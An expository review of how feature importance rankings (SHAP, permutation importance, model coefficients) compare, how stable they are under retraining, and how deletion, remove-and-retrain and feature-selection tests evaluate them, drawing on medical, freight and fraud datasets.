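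At the other extreme, *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning*, a study of which thyroid nodules are malignant, found the same six leading features in a logistic regression's coefficients and in the SHAP values of a forest and of boosted trees. SHAP values for the logistic regression itself correlated less with that model's own standardised coefficients (0.85) than with the SHAP ranking of the boosted trees (0.88).

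The correlation can fall below 1 here even if the SHAP values are exact. A standardised coefficient scales with the feature's standard deviation, while mean absolute SHAP for log-odds scales with the feature's average distance from its mean. These are equal for a yes-or-no finding present in half of patients, but when the finding is present in one patient in twenty, the average distance is less than half the standard deviation. Mean absolute SHAP therefore moves rare findings down the list relative to common ones, even though both measures come from the same model.

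### The case for triangulation

In *Comparison of feature importance measures as explanations for classification models*, Saarela and Jauhiainen (2021) compared the coefficients of a penalised logistic regression with a random forest's impurity importance, and added LIME explanations for a few cases. They did not use SHAP or permutation importance. The most important features differed between techniques, and Saarela and Jauhiainen recommended combining several. They gave the best-known kind of argument for comparing rankings, which is that a conclusion reached by different techniques more likely reflects "genuine aspects of the data".

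Each model was trained 100 times on the real labels and 100 times on shuffled labels, and a feature counted as important if it scored significantly higher with the real labels. One dataset describes 207 runners, 117 of them with knee injuries, using 85 features such as joint angles and muscle strength. On this dataset, 61 features were important for logistic regression and 22 for the forest, with 13 in common.

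Two quite different models picked 61 and 22 of the 85 features, and 13 features were on both lists. Random picks would have shared about 16, so being on both lists is no evidence that a feature matters beyond the evidence from each list separately.

The other dataset contains 30 measurements of cells from breast tumours. Logistic regression flagged 29 of them, including all nine that the forest flagged. This is weak evidence of agreement, because at least eight of the nine had to be shared. Comparing lists of equal length is fairer. Of the nine features with the largest logistic regression coefficients, five were among the forest's nine, compared with about three expected by chance.

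Both models classified the tumours almost perfectly, so neither list is likely to come from a bad model. Many of the measurements are nearly interchangeable, like a cell's radius and its perimeter, and a model can use either one. On the same data, *The Attribution Impossibility* found that retraining a model reversed the SHAP order of such near-duplicates 28% to 48% of the time.

Triangulation, or checking a result with several methods, works when the methods make different mistakes. Importance scores computed from the same 207 runners, or from the same model, can share errors. Saarela and Jauhiainen did use different models, but when the models' importance lists disagree, the cause could be either the models or the importance measures.

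### What counts as close agreement

A tau of 0.82 or 0.41 is easier to judge if we know how closely one method's rankings agree when a model is retrained. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) trained several types of model repeatedly with different random seeds and compared the SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of seeds. The average Spearman correlation was 0.92 for a linear model but only 0.76 to 0.79 for a random forest and boosted trees. For typical data, a Spearman correlation in that lower range corresponds to a tau a little under 0.6.

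The forest's 0.82 for SHAP and permutation importance is high by that standard, since two scores of one Alzheimer's model agreed better than one score of two freight models trained on the same data. This makes sense because two scores of one model reflect the same chance effects of training. For the same reason, high agreement within a model doesn't show whether the ranking would survive retraining. The forest's 0.35 and the boosted trees' 0.41 are below the standard, so the choice of score may have mattered more than chance differences in training. The comparison is rough because the freight data had about four times as many features.

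The freight study also found that the top of a ranking can be stable when the full ranking is not, and vice versa. For the tree models, the Jaccard index for the top five features was 0.76 to 0.80 across seeds, and most of the changes in rank were among features with scores near zero. For a simple neural network, the index was only 0.38, which corresponds to fewer than three shared features out of five. When the researchers averaged over seeds and compared different types of model, the index ranged from 0.11 to 1.00.

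Scores with similar definitions agree more closely. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares its own method of dividing up predictions with three versions of SHAP on five datasets and reports average Spearman correlations between 0.91 and 0.93. The paper states that these correlations don't establish accuracy against a known right answer.

The same limit applies to every study in this section. Even a single forest with a tau of 0.35 is enough to show that the scores aren't interchangeable, but a comparison on real data can't show which score was right. It also can't show how often the scores disagree in general, because published datasets are not a random sample of the problems people work on. Bloch and Friedrich's figures come from one fitted model of each type, so the contrast between the forest and the boosted trees might not appear again after retraining.

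Researchers could learn more from the same data by changing one condition at a time. Xu and colleagues did this by computing permutation importance on both training and test rows. *Machine learning for Alzheimer's disease progression under extreme class imbalance* (2026), which uses both SHAP and permutation importance, checked whether the leading features stayed the same when the model trained on different parts of the data. Either check can show why rankings disagree, but not which ranking is right.

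### Whether a ranking makes medical sense

When the correct ranking is unknown, medical researchers often ask whether a ranking fits what they already know about the disease. *Introducing a gatekeeping system for amyloid status assessment in mild cognitive impairment* computed permutation importance, with 1,000 shuffles per feature, to check whether its models were biologically plausible. Bloch and Friedrich relied on plausibility throughout. They expected small brain volumes, ApoE ε4 and poor test scores to raise the predicted risk, and mostly found that they did.

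This check can catch gross errors. If a model associated good memory with dementia, the data or the code would almost certainly contain an error. But the check's value depends on how likely a bad model is to fail it, and Bloch and Friedrich's results include a bad model that passed.

They had also trained classifiers to distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people, including a forest that used brain volumes, age, sex and education. Its accuracy on the ADNI test set was 63.7%, against 62.6% for always guessing "impaired". They then applied it to a third study, OASIS, with 704 healthy people and 19 impaired ones. Given one person from each group, the forest assigned the higher risk to the impaired person only 45% of the time, no better than chance. Its SHAP plots still showed small brain volumes raising the predicted risk, which is consistent with medical knowledge.

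The implausible result in the same plots was more useful, because it warned of a problem with the model. The forest predicted a higher risk of impairment for younger people, which is medically backwards but correct for the ADNI data. The impaired people in ADNI were on average a year younger than the healthy ones, while in OASIS they were eight years older. The SHAP values accurately described a pattern that the forest had learned from the way ADNI recruited its volunteers. Bloch and Friedrich suggest that differences like this might explain why the model didn't transfer.

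A feature ranking can also easily look plausible when researchers have already chosen features relevant to the disease. Almost any ranking of brain volumes, memory scores and a known risk gene would look sensible. When Bloch and Friedrich predicted who would develop Alzheimer's, forward selection made 23 choices across the six classifiers, including 19 different scan features. The selected features hardly overlapped between classifiers, yet Bloch and Friedrich could cite earlier research linking the selected brain regions to the disease.

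People can often explain an unexpected result too, and a plausibility check that accepts either direction of an association doesn't test the direction. Several of the models associated more years of education with progression to Alzheimer's disease, which Bloch and Friedrich call implausible. But someone could argue that educated people compensate for early damage, so their disease is more advanced by the time doctors notice an impairment.

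Adding features that can't matter would make the check stricter. For example, Loecher's Titanic data included passenger ID numbers, and a ranking that showed them as important plainly reflected noise. Researchers could also write down the ranking they expect before computing it.

For the forest with 79 groups, SHAP ranked the hippocampus and its neighbours first, while permutation importance ranked the memory scores first. Alzheimer's disease damages those brain regions and impairs memory, so a neurologist would find both rankings believable and could not use plausibility to choose between them.

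## Tests that retrain the model or remove features

Researchers could not tell from medical knowledge whether the hippocampus or the memory scores mattered more to the Alzheimer's random forest. An experiment on the model can sometimes settle such a question without a second importance score. Researchers can retrain the model and check whether the ranking stays the same, or remove the highest-ranked features and measure how much the predictions change.

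### A limit on stable rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can have all of these properties if two training runs disagree about the order of two features:

- Faithful: whenever a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

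To prove this, suppose one run produces a model that scores income above debt, and another produces a model that scores debt above income. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say income. A stable ranking then puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that scores debt higher.

Caraker and colleagues also argue that such disagreements are inevitable when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If training involves some randomness and treats all columns alike, models rank each feature above the other equally often, so any fixed ranking of the two is wrong for half the models.

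The short proof never uses the correlation, although the abstract presents this as a result about correlated features. Two independent features with equal effects would also swap ranks at random, though their scores would stay close together. Correlation makes the scores vary more, because a model can rely almost entirely on one feature of the pair and lose little accuracy. But correlation alone doesn't make swaps frequent. In breast cancer data, the average area of a tumour's cells and a measure of their concavity had a correlation of 0.82, but retraining reversed their order only 2% of the time because one was clearly more important.

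Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the core theorem with no assumption beyond the disagreement between models. It also verified several numerical bounds, but those depend on assumptions about how boosted trees divide their splits between features. One bound gives the favoured feature of a pair 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In simulations, the favoured feature had only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits, depending on the depth of the trees. Real trees don't meet the assumptions behind the bounds, and Caraker and colleagues advise treating the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

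*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) explains why boosting favours one feature of a pair. A feature chosen for an early split changes the errors that later trees fit, which makes it more likely to be chosen again. The trees in a random forest train independently, so the forest should divide credit between the two features more evenly as trees are added.

### How often retraining changes the order

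Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted models on the breast cancer data with different random seeds. Two of the 30 features, "worst" perimeter and "worst" area, measure the largest cells in each sample and have a correlation of 0.98. Their order in the ranking by SHAP importance differed between runs 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%.

Some of the instability in this experiment came from the data, because each seed also changed which rows the model trained on and which rows SHAP explained. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 were unstable, meaning their order differed more than 10% of the time. When all the models used the same rows, 102 pairs were unstable.

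A survey of 77 public datasets found instability in 52 of them, or 68%. A dataset counted as unstable if it had only one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 that at least three of 20 models ranked in the opposite order from the majority. A dataset with many features has many correlated pairs, which helps explain why the rate was 93% for datasets with 20 or more features and 35% for smaller ones. The unstable pair could also be near the bottom of the ranking, so the 68% doesn't measure how often retraining would change a list of the top five.

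Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP on the breast cancer data, with 91% of pairs unstable, compared with 41% for TreeSHAP. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable by SHAP, 175 were also unstable by permutation importance. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 164, given the 91% rate, so the overlap is weak evidence that correlation is the cause of the instability, though Caraker and colleagues take it as confirmation. A simpler explanation for much of the difference between the methods is that most of the permutation scores are probably close to zero, so their order depends on noise. Parr and colleagues found that shuffling any one of these measurements barely changes accuracy.

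### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy, called DASH, that gives up completeness. The analyst trains many models, averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them, and reports a tie when the difference between two features is small compared with how much that difference varies between models. With enough models, interchangeable features have nearly equal averages.

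Getting a stable feature order can require averaging many models. The order of worst perimeter and worst area differed 45% of the time between single models and 30% of the time between averages of 25 models. The paper reports that the rate fell to zero for averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. Their formula suggests that reducing the rate to 5% for this pair requires averaging about 120 models.

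XGBoost produces the same model for every seed unless it is set to sample rows or columns at random, which it doesn't do by default. An analyst who changes only the seed could therefore average 25 copies of one explanation and wrongly conclude that it is perfectly stable.

Averaging also makes the explanation less faithful to the model in use. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants got a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging gave every applicant a stable reason, but a lender normally decides with one model. If that model relied on an applicant's bonus and the average ranks salary first, the rejection letter gives a reason that didn't drive the decision. The average is more useful to someone who wants to know which features this kind of model tends to use.

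*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) recommends combining the models into one ensemble and computing importance for the ensemble. In simulations with a known answer, this gave smaller errors than averaging the separate models' importances. The rankings also changed less when the researchers used different parts of the data. If the lender also uses the ensemble to make decisions, the explanation describes the model that rejected the applicant.

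### Similar accuracy, different explanations

Retraining one type of model is a mild test, because an analyst could often have chosen another type with about the same accuracy. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief examined both retraining and switching to another type of model. They used data on 5,964 international shipments of HIV medicines, test kits and other health supplies to predict whether each shipment went by air rather than by truck or ship.

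Four of the 47 features were numerical: the quantity, value, unit price and weight of the shipment. The rest were yes-or-no columns, 38 for the destination country and five for the type of product. The researchers left out the freight cost and the pack price because both came too close to revealing the answer.

They trained a logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and boosted trees on 100 random splits of the data. Average test accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%, compared with 75.8% for always guessing "air". For 20 of the splits, they explained 100 test shipments per model with Kernel SHAP and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value.

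After averaging over the 20 splits, the feature rankings of different models had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98. But the Jaccard index for the top five features averaged only 0.44, so two models typically shared about three of the five. The correlations were high because of the many features that barely mattered to any model.

Destinations, especially Nigeria and Zambia, received much of the credit in the logistic regression and the two smaller networks. In the largest network and the tree ensembles, more went to quantity, price, weight and value. A logistics team's explanation of what determines the mode of transport would therefore depend on which model it had chosen. Balfaqih and Arief suggest acting only on features that rank high in every model, such as quantity and the Nigeria column, and treating the others as hypotheses to check.

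Some of the disagreement may come from how the study counted features. Splitting the destination into 38 columns splits its importance among them, so a model that relies heavily on destination may have only one or two countries in its top five. Scoring the destination as a single feature could raise or lower the overlap.

*Acoustic Features of Sustained Phonation for Schizophrenia Classification* showed a similar gap between the full ranking and the top features. It ranked 50 features of voice recordings by a random forest's impurity importance. Between forests trained on different parts of the data, the full rankings had an average correlation of 0.82, while the Jaccard index for the top 15 features was 0.56, or about 11 shared features.

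### Deleting the top features

Balfaqih and Arief then tested whether each model really used the features that its explanation ranked highest. In a deletion test, the analyst replaces the leading features with uninformative values, runs the same model again and measures how much the predictions change. The researchers replaced five features at a time with their averages in the training data:

| Features replaced | Change in predicted probability | Predictions that switched class |
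|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Five random features | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

An average is an odd replacement for a yes-or-no column, because no shipment goes 12% to Nigeria. The researchers therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features. (This version has its own odd rows, since it can send a shipment to two countries at once.)

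Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the models' explanations disagree because the models really use different features. The test supports this, but random features are easy to beat. Five random columns include fewer than one of the four numerical features on average, and many of the country columns are for destinations that received only a few shipments. A comparison with features chosen by permutation or built-in importance would have been stricter. The test also can't show whether the top five are in the right order, because replacing all five has the same effect however they are ranked.

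### Why SHAP does well in deletion tests

Deletion tests are partly circular when used to evaluate Shapley values. In the two-feature classifier, suppose the input is (1, 1) and features are replaced with their values in the baseline (0, 0). Replacing x1 first lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.2 and then to 0.1, while replacing x2 first lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.1. A ranking scores better when the prediction falls faster, so ranking x1 first gets the better score.

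The Shapley values for this baseline, 0.6 and 0.2, also rank x1 first. They come from the same four predictions, so the test compares an average of these predictions with some of the predictions that went into it.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) showed in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that sorting features by their Shapley values gives the best possible score if the model is additive or an increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression. For these models, SHAP's top score follows from the algebra when the test and the attributions use the same baseline, so it can't show whether that baseline was a sensible choice. The freight study's replacement values differed from its SHAP background, so its result wasn't guaranteed, but the test and the SHAP calculation still had much in common.

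With interactions, the Shapley order can lose. Suppose a prediction is 0.1 at the baseline. It rises by 0.4 if x1 or x2 has its actual value (having both adds nothing more) and by 0.3 if x3 does. The Shapley values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so x3 ranks first. Deleting x3 first is the best choice. But an insertion test starts at the baseline and restores the features one at a time, and there the best choice is to begin with x1:

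| Order of restoring | After one feature | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the same model and baseline, the Shapley ranking passes one test and fails the other because deleting one of several redundant features has little effect, while restoring one has a large effect.

The choice of replacement values can also change how explanation methods rank. Hama and colleagues compared six methods on a neural network that predicts a physical quantity from records of particle collisions. Kernel SHAP had the best average score in every comparison, but LIME's rank on the insertion test depended on the baseline. It came third when the baseline was another real collision and fifth when it was the average of all collisions. One case had a score above 150 units, although no real collision in the data had a value above 110,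 because the network gave extreme output for a mixture of two collisions. Deletion tests, like marginal Shapley values, can be distorted by the model's response to such artificial mixtures.

### Removing information and training again

Training a new model without the deleted information avoids judging a model on inputs it has never seen. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called this approach ROAR, for "remove and retrain". (The lead author is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) They worked with image classifiers, whose features are pixels:

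1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels in each image, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A bigger drop counts in favour of the method.

A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.7% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were blanked out, but new networks trained on the blanked images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held plenty of information, and most of the original network's failure came from how unfamiliar the blanked images were. The basic importance methods tested this way, which did not include SHAP, were no better than choosing pixels at random.

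A retrained model can also rely on other features in place of the removed ones, so ROAR measures information in the data rather than the original classifier's use of a feature. In the earlier example where x3 copies x1, removing x1 and retraining does not lower accuracy. An explanation that ranks x1 first would therefore look wrong, even though it describes the original classifier correctly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set is removed, so they test several levels of removal.

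Images contain many such substitutes. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), researchers removed the pixels ranked highest by DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and retrained the networks. Accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Methods that highlight smooth patches did better, and when the researchers smoothed the output of their own method, it did as well as the best. A likely reason is that a network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, which are also missing when a solid patch is removed.

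The same can happen with tabular data. Hama and colleagues applied ROAR to the collision data and to house prices in Bangalore, using Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In both datasets the error rose almost linearly as they removed features, so removing the supposedly important ones increased it about as much as removing the others. They suggest that either the methods had failed to find the important predictors or most predictors had substitutes. The second explanation is more likely, because Kernel SHAP had performed best in their deletion tests on the same data.

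Another problem arises when the test removes different features from different rows. If an explanation method ranks x1 highest for high-risk patients and x2 highest for everyone else, a model retrained after the top feature is removed can tell the groups apart by which column is blank. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) stresses that the accuracy a retrained model can reach depends on how much information the altered data contain about the label, and those data include the pattern of blanks.

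In *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training a separate model for each set of remaining columns. They used boosted trees to predict wine quality, house prices and the severity of Parkinson's disease. They also built a ranking to do well on a perturbation test, which adds random noise to the leading features and measures the change in the prediction.

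In the larger models, this ranking and SHAP had the same top feature in only 13% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset and the amount of noise. The purpose-built ranking nearly always beat SHAP on the perturbation test, but SHAP did better when one to three features were removed and the models were retrained. Both results can hold because adding a little noise shows how sensitive a prediction is to small changes near the case, while retraining shows how well other columns can replace the missing ones. A method that does well on one test may therefore be a poor guide to what the other measures.

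### Choosing features with a ranking

Feature selection is a more practical version of remove-and-retrain. The analyst keeps the same top-ranked columns for every row, trains a new model on them and checks its accuracy. *Feature selection strategies* applied this to 284,807 credit card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The researchers ranked 30 features by SHAP and by built-in importance for five tree-based classifiers, and kept the top 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15. They concluded that models trained on the features chosen by built-in importance detected fraud better, and recommended built-in importance for large datasets, partly because it needs no extra computation.

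The two published rankings for one of the classifiers, Extra Trees (a relative of the random forest), have the same top three features and the same top ten, in a different order. A new model trained on those three or ten columns has the same information whatever their order, so any difference in performance at those sizes can't reflect the quality of the rankings. At the other sizes, the lists differ by only one or two features, which leaves little to compare. The researchers also ranked the features on the whole dataset before setting test rows aside, which probably made both methods look better than they would on new transactions.

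*Strategic inputs* (2025) also found little difference between a Shapley-based ranking and permutation importance. It compared them on ten datasets, keeping the top 80% of features each time. For classifiers, the average loss of accuracy relative to the full model was less than 4% with both methods. This is an easy test, because a ranking does well unless it puts an irreplaceable feature in the bottom fifth.

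*Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) used importance scores to decide which features to keep while evolving new ones. SHAP and built-in coefficients led to equally good models in the vast majority of comparisons, as expected for linear models, where both scores depend on the same coefficients. The coefficients did better than drop-and-refit scores when features were correlated, because the procedure could discard a useful feature that had a low drop-and-refit score.

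A good ranking of single features can still lead to a poor choice of feature set. In the earlier example with a correlated pair and an independent feature, the Shapley shares of explained variance rank the pair first. The pair explains 0.40 of the variance, but one of the pair and the independent feature would together explain 0.52. Marginal SHAP, permutation importance and the coefficients all lead to the better set because they rank the independent feature first. An analyst who wants a small set of features would do better to compare the accuracy of whole sets, as Bloch and Friedrich's forward selection did.
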